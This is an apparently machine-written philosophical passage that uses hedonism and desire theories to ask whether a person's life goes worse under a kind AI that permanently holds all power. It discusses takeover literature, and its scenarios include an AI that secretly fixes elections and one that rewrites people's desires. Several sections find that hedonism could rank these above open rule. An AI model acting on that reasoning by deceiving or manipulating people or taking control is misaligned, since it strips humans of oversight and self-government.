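# How rival theories of wellbeing judge a comfortable life without control

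## The case to be judged and what wellbeing means

In philosophy, wellbeing is how well a life goes for the person living it. Philosophers have argued since antiquity about what it consists of, but their theories lead to the same conclusion in most ordinary cases, such as that someone with good health, close friends and few worries is doing well. The theories may lead to different conclusions if a powerful AI keeps humans safe, healthy and comfortable but leaves them permanently unable to change who is in charge. In this report, "custody" means that condition.

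Our example is Ines, who lives under custody. She is forty-one and healthy, has a house near the sea, a husband she chose and two daughters, and sings in a choir. Nobody in her town goes hungry. She doesn't need a job, but she restores old wooden boats because she likes the work, although a machine could do it better in an afternoon. She is allowed to move house, divorce, change her religion, leave the choir, and say in public that she hates the arrangement.

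Neither she nor anyone else can alter it. The AI makes the laws and decides how people may use land and energy, which research goes ahead, and whether anyone settles beyond Earth. It may ask people for their opinions, but it doesn't have to act on them. No election, strike or revolt could remove it, and no later generation will be better placed to try. The comforts never lapse, though no human could stop the AI from withdrawing them.

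### Four versions of custody, and a free future

Ines's life so far is an example of *open custody*, in which people know the truth and run their private lives while the AI decides all collective matters. In *managed custody*, the AI decides private matters as well. It chooses Ines's home, occupation and husband, perhaps better than she would have, and she cannot refuse.

*Concealed custody* is open custody plus a false belief. Ines votes, follows the debates in parliament and thinks that humans govern, but the AI fixes every result that matters. The physicist Max Tegmark imagined arrangements similar to both in his book *Life 3.0*. In Conn's (2017) summary, *AI Aftermath Scenarios*, everybody under a "benevolent dictator" knows that the AI runs society and most people approve, while a "protector god" preserves people's feeling of control and hides so well that many doubt it exists.

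In *reshaped custody* the AI has altered people's desires so that they want nothing it withholds. It removed Ines's wish for self-government, so she does not miss it. People in open custody might also lose interest in politics over the years, as people often do with things they cannot have, but the AI would not have altered their desires directly. *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, published by the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, counts it as a death when an AI gives someone wildly different preferences without informed consent and so turns them into an extremely different person. The change in reshaped custody has to be milder than that, because if Ines did not survive it, she would have no later life to judge.

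The comparison case is the *free future*, in which humans survive with the same comforts and keep control. For a fair comparison, its AI must be just as capable, so that Ines's boats are as unnecessary there as under custody. People in the free future may also delegate a great deal to machines. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) defines permanent disempowerment as the lasting loss of both meaningful influence over civilisation's course and any realistic means of regaining it, and stresses that delegation alone does not amount to this. For example, people who can still overrule or replace the system that runs their power grid have kept control of it.

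The difference between the two futures is easy to exaggerate for Ines personally. In the free future she has one voice among billions and may never sway a collective decision. *Levels of Doom*, an essay on how people talk past one another about AI risk, makes the related point that many people already feel both disempowered and fine. Custody takes away Ines's very small share in the decisions of billions, along with her standing as a member of a self-governing people. Much of the disagreement among theories of wellbeing is about whether a loss of that kind can make her own life worse.

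### What "powerless" means

In *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*, the philosopher Adam Bales usefully distinguishes power *over* someone, roughly the ability to get them to do what they otherwise would not, from power *to* do things, the capacity to undertake a broad range of actions. If one party gains illegitimate power over another, the other loses out, but power to do things can grow for everyone involved. For example, a researcher who cures a cancer gains wealth and the options that go with it, and her patients gain options too. An AI could therefore become enormously capable without making humans less capable. Whether humans lose capability depends on how the AI gets its power and what it does with it.

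Bales then distinguishes three ways in which humans might lose power. Domination is being under illegitimate power. Incapacitation is losing the capacity to build a flourishing life by getting food and shelter, forming relationships and finding meaning from day to day. Disenfranchisement is humanity's loss of influence over the shape of civilisation. These categories apply to custody even though Bales mostly assumes an AI with no concern for human flourishing and custody does not. All four versions of custody involve permanent disenfranchisement. Open custody adds little incapacitation, since Ines still arranges her own daily life. Managed custody adds an unusual kind of incapacitation, in which she has the home and the marriage but lacks the power to build them for herself.

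Bales leaves open what makes power illegitimate, so his account does not settle whether a kind AI dominates Ines. He borrows the philosopher Amy Allen's example of an honourable basketball coach, who directs the players with their consent and for their good without disempowering them. The AI in Ines's world cares for her interests as the coach does for the players', but she never agreed to its control and cannot opt out of it. Sparrow (2023), in *Friendly AI will still be our master*, gives a firmer answer, writing that "the pets of kind owners are still pets". He adopts the political philosopher Philip Pettit's view that one party dominates another if it *can* interfere in the other's choices at will, even if it never does. On that view a friendly superintelligence dominates everyone, because only its own good will restrains it.

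Humanity could lose control over AI without suffering a loss of this sort. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) describes how humanity might keep control of the things it cares about without directly controlling AI systems. Bales describes a case that comes close: AIs run the rest of the galaxy while humans keep most of the Earth's resources and govern themselves there. These humans have no say in the overall course of civilisation, but they still write their own laws. Custody is harsher because humans no longer write the laws they live under.

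Redundancy is the condition in which AI does every task better than people. It can exist without powerlessness. *Deep Utopia* (Bostrom, 2024) imagines a world that develops superintelligence safely and governs it well, but where human labour is still obsolete. People can also be powerless and very useful, as conquered peoples have often been to their conquerors. Because custody and redundancy would probably arrive together, it would be easy to blame one for the harms of the other. If Ines feels that her boats are pointless, she would have the same complaint in the free future, because it is about redundancy rather than custody.

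Some evidence suggests that people respond differently to having no work and to having no say. *Work, Wellbeing, and Choice* (2026), a review of findings on employment, reports that people who leave the workforce voluntarily may fare much better than people pushed out of it, even when their material circumstances are the same. This helps separate redundancy from the loss of private choice. It is much less informative about the loss of collective control, because whether to give up one's own job is a private decision, and Ines can still make such decisions in open custody.

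### Why some writers expect this outcome

Vladimir Nesov, who writes about the long-run consequences of AI, thinks that a comfortable but powerless humanity is a likely result of current AI development. In *Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline*, Nesov starts from the premise that a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than any human, would have no use for people. Nesov finds this somewhat reassuring, because factory-farmed animals suffer as a side effect of farmers extracting something valuable from them, and an AI with nothing to extract from humans would lack that reason to treat them badly. Once its advantage was large enough, it would have no reason to fear them either. It would be short of matter and computing power rather than know-how, so it could run whatever it set aside for humans about as well as is possible in principle. Humans could then live well if the AI cared even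 slightly about their survival and wellbeing, perhaps as a residue of its training on human writing. Nesov compares this to the regard people might have for a civilisation of octopuses that they could spare while giving up almost nothing. Redwood Research estimates that keeping humans alive would take probably well under a billionth of the resources that AIs would eventually command. The same arithmetic explains why humans would stay powerless, since giving them a real share of the roughly four billion reachable galaxies would take far more resources than giving them good lives.

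People may lose control even without a takeover. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) describes firms and governments replacing people with AI one step at a time, because those that hold back fall behind. In the milder version, which the paper calls relative disempowerment, people keep their wealth and purchasing power but gradually lose influence over the economy. Kulveit and colleagues regard this as an enormous loss of human potential even if nobody's quality of life drops below today's, and they class permanent disempowerment, like extinction, as an existential catastrophe. But that potential belongs to humanity's future as a whole, and how much worse its loss makes the life of someone like Ines is a question about wellbeing.

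### Wellbeing, welfare goods and the neutral level

Wellbeing differs from other kinds of value because it concerns what is good for someone. The entry *Well-Being* in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates this with a gift to charity, which may be morally good, and good for the people it helps, but that leaves open whether giving it was good for the giver. Similarly, Custody might be unjust, or a sad end to human history, without making Ines's life go worse for her. Sparrow's conclusion that she is unfree does not settle whether her life goes worse for her, and Luck (2024), in *Freedom, AI and God*, replies to him by asking whether domination by a friendly AI would be such a bad outcome.

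A welfare good is something that makes a life better in itself and not only through what it leads to. Money is the standard example of a merely instrumental good, worth having for what it buys. People have usually needed some political power to protect their food, safety and families, so it is hard to tell whether they also value it for its own sake. Custody removes most of power's instrumental value, because the AI supplies food and safety whether or not people have power. If Ines is still worse off than she would be in the free future, the cause must be either the loss of a welfare good or something that diminishes the ones she has left, such as a nagging resentment.

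A life could be much worse than one in the free future and still be above the neutral level, the level of wellbeing at which a life is neither good nor bad for the person living it. *Better than nothing* (Brown 2023) examines several definitions of this level and finds that each fits some theories of wellbeing and not others. On one definition, a life is good if it is better for the person than never existing, but some philosophers, including Brown, doubt that the comparison makes sense, since a person who never exists has no life to compare. On another, a life is good if it contains more good than bad. Brown's counterexample uses the view that pain counts double, so that a life with *x* units of pleasure and *y* units of pain has the value *x* − 2*y*. A life with 12 units of pleasure and 8 of pain then has a value of −4, and a life with 1 unit of pleasure and 2 of pain has a value of −3.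 The definition makes the first life good and the second bad, although the first is worse.

Comparing each life with an empty one, such as a permanent coma with no pleasure or pain, avoids this result, because the empty life scores zero and both of the others score below it. The empty life works well enough as the neutral level for any theory that adds up goods and bads, provided one accepts that such a life is neutral and not bad.

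Surveys do not easily resolve this difficulty. Happier Lives Institute's *Current estimates of the neutral point and some conceptual notes* (2026) observes that the natural place for neutrality on a life-satisfaction scale from 0 to 10 is the middle, but that a substantial number of people worldwide rate their lives below 5. The term also has a different meaning in population ethics. According to Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' review of *Weighing Lives*, its author, the economist and philosopher John Broome, uses "neutral level" for the wellbeing at which adding a person makes a population neither better nor worse. That is a judgement about the world, whereas the neutral level for Ines concerns only what her life is worth to her.

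### The families of theories

Hedonists hold that wellbeing is the balance of pleasant over unpleasant experience and nothing else. They understand pleasure broadly, and include the satisfaction of finishing a boat as well as the enjoyment of a warm bath. Jeremy Bentham measured pleasures by their intensity and duration; John Stuart Mill thought some were also of higher quality.

Desire theorists hold that a life goes well to the extent that the person gets what she wants. What she wants must actually happen, and believing that it has happened is not enough. These theorists disagree mainly about which desires count: those of the moment, those about the shape of a whole life, or those the person would have if she knew all the relevant facts.

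Value-fulfilment theorists, such as the philosopher Valerie Tiberius, define wellbeing by a person's values rather than by her wants, as desire theorists do. Her values are the relationships, projects and ideals that she cares about in a lasting way and uses to judge how her life is going. Wellbeing is succeeding by these values over time, so satisfying a passing craving adds little to it.

Objective-list theorists think that several things are good for people whether or not they want or enjoy them. Knowledge and friendship appear on most lists, and some philosophers add autonomy. The items need not all belong on the list for the same reason.

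Perfectionism, which descends from Aristotle, holds that wellbeing is developing and using the capacities central to human nature, reason above all. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy treats it as a kind of objective-list theory. Perfectionism and other objective-list theories may recommend much the same life for different reasons.

The economist Amartya Sen and the philosopher Martha Nussbaum developed the capability approach in their work on how to judge whether people are doing well, especially in poor countries. The approach distinguishes functionings from capabilities. Functionings are the things a person is or does, such as being well nourished or singing in a choir, and capabilities are the real freedoms to achieve them. Two people can have identical functionings but very different capabilities if only one of them could have lived differently.

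## Hedonism: only what is felt can be lost

Hedonists judge custody more leniently than most of their rivals, because they count Ines's loss of power against her life only if it changes how that life feels to her. The best case for this view starts from what Bramble calls the experience requirement in *A New Defense of Hedonism about Well-Being* (2016). On this requirement, something can benefit or harm a being only if it affects what her experiences are like. Many people find this obvious. If the AI decided one night to leave a distant galaxy unsettled, and Ines never felt any effect, it is hard to see how the decision could have made her life worse.

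Bramble also has an argument for people who don't share the intuition. He reasons that if fame or success could benefit someone without affecting her experience, it could also benefit her after her death. But Vincent van Gogh and Emily Dickinson lived in loneliness and despair, and their enormous posthumous fame did not make their lives fortunate. Bramble concludes that nothing can benefit or harm the dead, and that the experience requirement explains why. He admits that the argument isn't decisive, since posthumous fame might have helped van Gogh a little. A critic could add that van Gogh's life was so bad that no single good could have redeemed it, even one that came while he was alive.

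If the argument works, the permanence of custody matters much less to Ines's wellbeing than one might expect, because it can harm her only through what she feels about it while she is alive. Even if the AI rules for a billion years after she dies, that time cannot make her life worse.

Someone could accept the experience requirement without being a hedonist. Kraut (2024) holds that a life goes well through experiences such as loving and being loved, intellectual exploration and a sense of accomplishment, and that pleasure is only part of what makes these experiences valuable. On a view like this too, Ines loses something only if custody changes her experiences.

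### Adding up a life

Bentham, in *An Introduction to the Principles of Morals and Legislation*, measures a pleasure or pain by how certain it is and how soon it will come, as well as by its intensity and duration. Certainty and nearness matter when someone is choosing between prospects, but for a life looked at as a whole only intensity and duration remain. One adds up the pleasures, adds up the pains, and subtracts:

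value of a life = total of (intensity × duration) for pleasures − total of (intensity × duration) for pains

Suppose Ines lives to 100 under custody and, on a scale from 0 to 10, her pleasures average an invented 6 and her pains an invented 1. Her life scores 100 × (6 − 1) = 500. In a free society, she dies at 90 because voters delay a medical programme that the AI would have started at once. Political quarrels also raise her average pain to 1.2, so that life scores 90 × (6 − 1.2) = 432, which is 68 points lower. Resentment of the AI would cancel the difference if it added 0.68 to her average pain over the whole hundred years.

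This comparison is unfair because Ines gets an extra decade in only one future, though the free future is supposed to offer the same comforts. If she lives to 100 in both, the free life scores 480, and resentment at having no say that averages just over 0.2 is enough to put the free life ahead. Hedonism's verdict then depends on whether she minds having no say more than she minds politics.

Hedonists count the pleasures and pains that come from a person's vote toward her wellbeing, but not the vote itself. Bentham thought people value land only for the pleasures it lets them produce and the pains it lets them prevent, and a hedonist would view political power the same way.

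### Feeling pleasure and being pleased

Hedonists disagree about what pleasure is. On felt-quality accounts, which Bramble prefers, an experience is a pleasure because of how it feels. The usual objection is that pleasures have no feeling in common. Sunbathing, for example, is warm and drowsy, while a cold beer on a hot day is sharp and refreshing. On attitude-based accounts, pleasures have the person's attitude in common. Feldman (2007), in *Happiness and Subjective Desire Satisfaction*, builds his theory of happiness from cases of being pleased *about* something, which need not involve any pleasant sensation. His character Bob is pleased (+8) that he will soon be at a lake and displeased (−23) that it is motorcycle week nearby. If these are his only attitudes at that moment, his happiness is −15.

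The two accounts can have different implications for Ines. On Feldman's account, a person can be pleased or displeased about something only while she is thinking of it. If Ines thinks about the AI's rule for ten minutes a week, it displeases her only for those ten minutes. On a felt-quality account, it might affect her all day. Bramble borrows the philosopher Daniel Haybron's example of someone who stops noticing a whining refrigerator and discovers how unpleasant it was only when the noise stops. Powerlessness might similarly be a tension that Ines would never report and would recognise only if people regained control.

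Ines might also be missing a pleasure without knowing it. Bramble, in *The Role of Pleasure in Well-Being*, cites a patient of the neurologist Oliver Sacks who had never thought about the sense of smell but found life much poorer after losing it. Living among people who govern themselves might provide a similar background pleasure. This is speculation about human psychology, but it means a hedonist shouldn't treat Ines's cheerful answer to a questionnaire as conclusive.

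Bramble argues that only felt-quality accounts fit the experience requirement, because an attitude might change without changing how the experience feels. Mason (2007), in *The Nature of Pleasure*, also finds it implausible that a pleasure could have no feel, and suggests that Feldman treat being pleased as an attitude with its own feel. This change would bring the felt-quality and attitude accounts closer together, but it would also weaken the objection that pleasures have no feeling in common.

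### The four versions of custody

For a hedonist, open custody harms Ines through any resentment, humiliation or worry it causes her, and through the loss of any enjoyment she would have taken in self-government. A neighbour who lies awake furious about the arrangement loses a great deal. If Ines doesn't mind it, goes back to her boats and has no hidden unease, she loses almost nothing, even though the AI has the same power over both of them.

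Hedonists value achievement, autonomy, knowledge and relationships only for the enjoyment they bring. Crisp (2003), in *Hedonism Reconsidered*, observes that people usually enjoy these things, including the thought that they govern themselves. To test whether they are good without the enjoyment, he imagines a woman who writes a great novel, makes scientific discoveries and runs her own life, but takes no pleasure in any of it. He doubts that her life has any value for her. The example is persuasive against the view that achievement alone is enough for a good life, but weaker against the view that enjoyment is necessary and that enjoying a real achievement is better than enjoying an imaginary one.

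Crisp also suggests that people may prize accomplishment because early human groups rewarded it with food and status. He concedes that pleasure has an evolutionary history too, but thinks pleasure's value depends less on what other people admire.

Managed custody may be better for Ines than open custody, if the AI chooses well. Bramble describes Tom, an old man who despises the Beatles and cannot easily leave the house while his wife plays their records. To his horror, he finds himself enjoying a song. Bramble thinks the pleasure is good for Tom in one respect, even if his irritation outweighs it and his wife should have left him in peace. Similarly, a hedonist can say both that the AI wrongs Ines by assigning her a husband and that she is better off with him.

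Bramble argues that people cannot fake affection for years without getting small things wrong, so someone with an unloving partner misses some of the pleasures of love even if she never finds out why. An AI that cared about Ines's pleasure would therefore need to find her a husband who really loved her, but it would not need to let her choose him.

Under hedonism, concealing the AI's control does no harm in itself. Ines enjoys an election night just as much when the AI has secretly fixed the result, and she has no reason to feel humiliated by control she doesn't know about, so concealed custody will often score higher than open custody. The deception would lower her wellbeing if she discovered it or if something about her politicians seemed subtly false, but a sufficiently capable AI could prevent both.

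Hedonists could try to avoid this conclusion by giving less weight to pleasure in things that are not true. According to Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' review of *Pleasure and the Good Life*, Feldman considers this adjustment but rejects it because people who want it are looking at the deceived life from outside when they should imagine living it. This reply will convince few critics, because hedonists and their critics disagree about whether a life can go badly in ways invisible from inside. Robert Nozick's experience machine, an imaginary device that supplies any experience a person wants, raises the same issue. The reviewer's complaint about adjusted versions is still fair, because if truth changes how much a pleasure is worth, something besides pleasure and pain helps determine how good the life is. *A Hedonic Subjectivism* describes a neighbouring theory on which the things people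 take pleasure in are themselves good for them. On that theory, part of what Ines enjoys on election night, human self-government, would be missing.

Reshaped custody may be an improvement. If Ines's wish for self-government caused her pain, the AI removes the pain along with the wish. On a felt-quality account, this is her only gain, so a woman who never minded custody gains nothing. On the attitude-based account that Crisp defends, a pleasure is an experience that someone wants for how it feels, and the more strongly they want it, the greater the pleasure. The AI could then improve Ines's life by making her want her warm baths more intensely. Bramble objects to accounts of this kind by imagining a being that cannot experience friendship, love or art but likes seeing blue as much as we like those things. He thinks this being is unfortunate compared with us, however much it likes blue.

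### Whether hedonists can count the loss as serious

In *Utilitarianism*, Mill counts one pleasure as higher in quality than another if almost everyone who knows both well prefers it and would not give it up for any amount of the other. He attributes people's preference for using their higher faculties mainly to a sense of dignity, and mentions the love of liberty and personal independence as another possible explanation. If a comfortable life without control took away higher pleasures, then by Mill's test no amount of lower pleasure could make up for the loss.

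The standard objection, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes, is that Mill has stopped being a hedonist. If nobility makes a pleasure better without making it more pleasant, nobility is a good in its own right. Crisp replies that even simple pleasures differ in quality. Someone who has just read *Pride and Prejudice* may say that no amount of cold lemonade could give her as much enjoyment, and explain this by the novel's wit and characters. Those qualities explain why she enjoys the novel so much, but on Crisp's view only the enjoyment benefits her.

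Mill also gave a reason to expect that custody would destroy higher pleasures. In *Considerations on Representative Government* he imagines a good despot of "superhuman mental activity" who manages everything for a passive people. He argues that few of them will bother to think about public matters when their thoughts can have no effect. Their feelings shrink too, because people stop caring about a country they can do nothing for. Mill believed the capacity for nobler feelings dies easily from lack of use, so the loss would get worse over time.

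This is the best hedonist argument against custody, but it applies unevenly to the four versions. It fits managed custody best, because Mill expected the ordinary business of private life to keep some intelligence in use, and managed custody takes much of that business away. In open custody, Ines still has her family, choir and boats to occupy her mind. In concealed custody, she follows the debates and thinks her vote counts, so she keeps the mental exercise Mill feared would be lost. His argument therefore favours deceiving her over telling her the truth, a conclusion he would probably not have welcomed. Some of the loss would also be due to redundancy rather than custody, since much of people's thinking would have no practical use in the free future either.

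Mill's test has a further problem here because it requires judges who know both conditions well. Nobody has lived under a ruler that was reliably kind and impossible to remove, and people in reshaped custody might no longer be able to enjoy what they had lost. Mill could disqualify them for that reason, but he would still need other judges.

Bramble offers hedonists another way to go beyond Bentham's sum. He thinks that a pleasure that feels no different from those a person has already had adds nothing in itself to how good her life is as a whole, though it may still refresh her or keep her going. In his view, a life is good because of its great variety of intense pleasures, especially those of love, learning and art. On this view, the extra ten years that Ines gained under custody are worth little in themselves if they only repeat earlier years. If governing together has a pleasure unlike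 any other, its absence is a loss that more concerts would not make up for.

However, Bramble's theory treats pains the same way. Once Ines has felt a certain kind of resentment at its worst, thirty more years of it add nothing to the harm unless they bring a new kind of pain. This is hard to believe, and it makes custody look better. Most of the pleasures that Bramble ranks highest are also available in open custody, so on his version of hedonism, losing control is still a fairly small harm for someone like Ines.

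### The blissful oyster

If only pleasure matters, the best future might contain no one like Ines. Crisp imagines a soul in heaven who must choose between the life of the composer Joseph Haydn, which will last seventy-seven years, and the life of an oyster, which contains only mild pleasure but can last as long as the soul likes. If Haydn's life averages 5 on the scale used for Ines and the oyster's averages 0.01, Haydn's life scores 385, and by Bentham's method the oyster overtakes him after 38,500 years. Most people would still choose to be Haydn. An AI that followed Bentham's method might replace the choir and the boats with a life closer to the oyster's but far more pleasant.

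Hedonists can resist in two ways. Crisp can say that no quantity of oyster pleasure matches the enjoyment of composing a symphony, as with the lemonade and the novel. Bramble can say that the oyster's pleasures soon become pure repetition. Both replies depend on the bliss being dull. Astral Codex Ten's *Book Review*, a blog post about Bostrom's *Deep Utopia*, describes engineered bliss that is far from dull. A walk through the woods combines a parent's joy at the birth of a first child with Einstein's excitement at his first glimpse of relativity, and the afternoon brings a different mixture. The reviewer thinks many people would still see this as cheating. A hedonist can answer that if the people in the woods don't feel cheated, only onlookers have this complaint.

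Crisp then considers a harder case, in which an angel alters the soul's desires so that it passionately wants the oyster's experiences throughout its life. He accepts that the oyster's life could then be the better one. He suggests that we resist this conclusion because we strongly prefer lives like Haydn's and think creativity is valuable apart from any enjoyment. That may explain our resistance, but it does not show that we are mistaken. Reshaped custody is a much milder version of this case. A hedonist can still say that the AI had no right to alter Ines's desires, but if she now enjoys her life more, he has to conclude that the change was good for her.

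## Desire theories: which wants a powerless life frustrates

According to desire theories, custody can harm Ines without changing how anything feels to her, because her wellbeing depends on whether she gets what she wants. She may want things that no experience can supply, such as a vote that counts. These theories appeal to many people because they let the person herself settle what is good for her. Plant's *Life satisfaction and its discontents* describes an artist who is poor, often rejected and miserable, but who still judges this life better than an accountant's. A desire theorist can agree with the artist, while a hedonist has to say that the artist is wrong.

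### Actual, informed and global desires

The simplest desire theory counts every desire a person actually has. Heathwood, in *Desire-Fulfillment Theory*, illustrates the standard objection by imagining that he badly wants a slice of cherry pie but doesn't know he has developed a severe allergy to cherries. Informed-desire theories therefore count what he would want if he vividly appreciated all the relevant facts. These can't include facts about what is good for him, since the theory is supposed to explain those.

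Heathwood thinks the simple theory doesn't need this change. Eating the pie gives him one thing he wants but frustrates many later desires, such as the desire not to feel sick. Informed-desire theories also have a problem, because they can count something as good for a person who doesn't want it. If the philosopher James Griffin knew all about caviar, he might want it, but he has never acquired the taste, and a plate of it would do him no good now. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy concludes that a person must actually have a desire before its fulfilment can benefit her.

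Global theories count only desires about one's life as a whole, or about some part of it considered as a whole. Ines's wish to live under laws she helped to make is global, while her wish to finish sanding a hull before lunch is local. Plant argues that this is the theory many social scientists rely on when they ask people to rate their satisfaction with life from 0 to 10. In his view, the only way to judge how one's life is going overall is to compare it with how one wants it to go.

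The philosopher Daniel Haybron distinguishes the two theories by noting that life satisfaction is a state of mind, whereas whether a desire is satisfied depends on the world. If someone wants there to be cheese on the moon and an astronaut secretly leaves some there, the desire is satisfied but the person feels no more satisfied. Plant replies that each theory has versions that require the facts to be right and versions that don't. Even so, a survey can't be used to tell the two apart. Ines might rate her life 9 out of 10 in concealed custody while one of her strongest wishes about it goes unfulfilled.

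Plant himself rejects the theory. If a person's own judgement settles how well her life goes, she can make it go perfectly by deciding that it does, perhaps because two is a prime number. Governments could then stop improving people's circumstances and instead encourage them to think more highly of their lives, and an AI could do this much more effectively. People can't usually stop wanting something just by deciding to, so the objection is weaker against global desires than against life satisfaction, which is a reason to doubt that the two theories are the same.

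### Scoring Ines's desires

Parfit (1984), in *What Makes Someone's Life Go Best*, describes how a summing theory would score a life. Each desire gets a number in proportion to its strength, positive if the desire is fulfilled and negative if it isn't. Using negative numbers means counting frustration as a harm in itself and not only as a missed benefit. The weights below are invented totals for Ines's whole life.

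| Desire | Free future | Open custody | Managed custody | Concealed custody | Reshaped custody |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A loving family (global) | +9 | +9 | +9 | +9 | +9 |
| A real say in the laws she lives under (global) | +6 | −6 | −6 | −6 | 0 |
| Choosing her own home, work and husband (global) | +7 | +7 | −7 | +7 | +7 |
| Not being deceived about who governs her (global) | +5 | +5 | +5 | −5 | +5 |
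| Boats, choir and daily comforts (local) | +15 | +15 | +15 | +15 | +15 |
| **Total, all desires** | **42** | **30** | **16** | **20** | **36** |
| **Total, global desires only** | **27** | **15** | **1** | **5** | **21** |

Open custody scores 12 points below the free future whether all of Ines's desires count or only her global ones, because her local desires do equally well in both futures. Those 12 points are a larger share of the total when only global desires count: she keeps 15 of 27 points, compared with 30 of 42 when all her desires count. Managed custody scores lowest because it also overrides her private choices, even though the AI picked her a loving husband.

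The two theories also disagree about whether the AI can make up for what it has taken. Suppose it introduces Ines to an evening game that nobody invents in the free future. She comes to crave the game and can always play it, which adds 13 points. A summing theory now ranks open custody above the free future, by 43 to 42. A global theory doesn't, unless the game changes what she wants from her life as a whole.

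Parfit's best-known case against summing has the same structure. He imagines injecting someone with an addictive drug, so that she wakes every morning with an extremely strong desire for another dose, which he always supplies. Neither the desire nor the injection is pleasant or painful. She would rather not be an addict, but thousands of strong, satisfied morning desires outweigh that wish, so a summing theory implies that he has made her life better. Parfit finds this implausible. A global theory ignores the morning desires, because she has already taken them into account in preferring not to be addicted.

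Heathwood, in *An Opinionated Guide to “What Makes Someone’s Life Go Best”*, doubts that Parfit's drug case is possible. It is hard to imagine someone who badly wants an injection, knows she is getting it, and takes no pleasure in it. If she enjoys it, and it never harms her or runs out, then addicting her is something like getting her to love a daily apple. Heathwood compares her wish to be rid of the habit to an aversion to innocent pleasures left over from a severe religious upbringing. The comparison is reasonable for a harmless drug, but Ines's wish for a say in her own laws is harder to dismiss that way.

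Global theories give implausible results for beings that don't think about their lives as a whole. Plant points out that a dog can't, so the theory implies that setting a dog on fire would not reduce its wellbeing. The theory also implies that a person under custody who lived from day to day would have no wellbeing to lose. A theory that counts both kinds of desire but gives extra weight to global ones would avoid these results, though an AI could still make up for lost control by providing enough small satisfactions.

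### Wanting something and being attracted to it

The weight of 6 for self-government depends on what it means to want something. Heathwood (2019), in *Which Desires Are Relevant to Well-Being?*, distinguishes a disposition to try to get something from genuine attraction to it, which involves finding it appealing and feeling some enthusiasm for it. He thinks only genuine attraction matters to wellbeing. In one of his examples, a person craves the last slice of pizza but lets a friend have it, and never wishes she had chosen otherwise. She got what she most wanted in the behavioural sense, but most people would say she made a small sacrifice. Heathwood's theory implies the same, because the pizza was what attracted her.

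Ines may be in a similar position. She might vote to restore human government because she thinks it is right, yet find politics dreary. Her 6 would then fall close to zero, while a neighbour who longs to stand for parliament would keep the full weight. Heathwood still counts ideals, since people can care warmly about justice, but he excludes those a person serves only grudgingly.

Another of Heathwood's cases has a worrying implication for custody. Lois, a museum visitor, overhears someone say how horrible it would be to be eaten by a dinosaur. She now wants not to be eaten by one, and would choose this over almost anything else, but getting her wish doesn't improve her day. He thinks this is because she knows there is no danger and so can't feel strongly about it. He cites David Hume's observation that uncertainty strengthens the passions. People who are certain they will never govern themselves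 again might stop feeling strongly about self-government too. Their frustration would then count for less as the AI's rule became more secure. This wouldn't happen to everyone, since people go on longing for a dead husband or wife they know they will never see again.

### Why hidden control still harms her

Hedonism often ranks concealed custody above open custody. Most desire theories reverse the order, because a desire can go unfulfilled without the person finding out. Ines wants a real say in the laws and doesn't want to be deceived about who governs, and concealed custody frustrates both desires. Parfit gives the example of an exiled father who wants above all to be a good parent. His mistakes ruin his children's lives, but he never finds out. Parfit thinks a theory of this kind implies that the father has had a worse life, even if the damage appears only after his death.

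It is hard to say this without letting every distant event affect a person's wellbeing. Parfit imagines meeting a stranger who has a disease believed to be fatal, and strongly wanting him to recover. They never meet again, and the stranger recovers without Parfit knowing. It seems absurd that the recovery makes Parfit's life go better. He therefore counts only desires about one's own life, which include Ines's wishes for a say and for the truth. It is less clear whether they include a wish for human beings to shape the distant future.

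Heathwood's *Desire-Fulfillment Theory* considers another solution, on which a fulfilled desire benefits someone only if she is aware that it is fulfilled. Plant describes a version defended by Heathwood on which wellbeing consists in *believing* that one is getting what one wants. On this version, concealed custody scores 42, the same as the free future. A drawback of this solution is that it implies a secret affair does no harm to a wife who strongly wants her husband to be faithful, provided she never finds out. Anyone who thinks the affair harms her has the same reason to think that the fixed elections harm Ines. Parfit's restriction solves the problem of the stranger and still allows that both are harmed.

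### When the AI changes what she wants

Reshaped custody scores 36, higher than open custody, because Ines no longer has the wish that the AI refuses to fulfil. Something similar can happen without any interference. In Aesop's fable, a fox who can't reach some grapes decides that they are sour. The philosopher Jon Elster named his book *Sour Grapes* (1983) after this story and called such wants adaptive preferences, meaning wants that have shrunk or changed to fit what is available. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024) notes that in Elster's sense these changes are unintentional.

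Amartya Sen argued against measuring poor people's wellbeing by their desires. People with no hope of a better life may learn to want only what they can get, and a desire theory would then imply that they are doing well. Martha Nussbaum gave examples from India of women who put up with violent husbands or with lower pay than men because they saw this as a woman's lot. Both concluded that a person's wants are an unreliable guide to her wellbeing when she has learned to want little because of her circumstances.

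Ines's case is in one respect harder for a desire theorist than that of women who put up with violence. Those women still suffer from the violence, and many of their other desires go unfulfilled, so the theorist can point to those desires. Under reshaped custody, Ines is healthy and loved, and she may have no unfulfilled desires.

*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* also warns that if designers ignore the possibility that AI systems can influence what people want, doing so will probably be the best strategy under standard objectives. For example, an AI that aimed to maximise Ines's total in the table could gain 6 points by removing a single desire.

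The essay *Utilitarianism and the replaceability of desires and attachments* discusses a more drastic change, in an example adapted from the philosopher Richard Arneson. Arneson is happily married to Sam and devoted to his friends, philosophy and mountain biking. A pill would make him abandon all of these and want only to live alone and modestly, reading about science. Over his life, he would get more of what he wanted with the pill than without it. The essay argues that if he would rather not take the pill, taking it would be worse for him. Reshaped custody is like a milder version of this pill, given without consent. It removes only Ines's wish for self-government and leaves her family and her boats alone.

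On a global theory, Parfit's drug makes the addict worse off because she still wishes she were not addicted. Ines has no such wish, because the AI has changed, among other things, her desires about her life as a whole, and she is now content with all of it.

Parfit judges each possible life by the desires the person would have in it, and on that basis reshaped custody is better for Ines than open custody. Judging her life by the desires she actually has, before any change, fails because the verdict would depend on which life she got. Parfit illustrates this with a choice between reading *King Lear* at home and going to a party. Someone who stays at home may be glad of it all evening, but would have been just as glad to be at the party if she had gone. If her actual preferences decided the matter, whichever evening she chose would count as the better one. In the same way, Ines's actual desires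 would count against reshaping if the AI left her alone and in favour of it if the AI reshaped her.

### Whether the lost desire still counts

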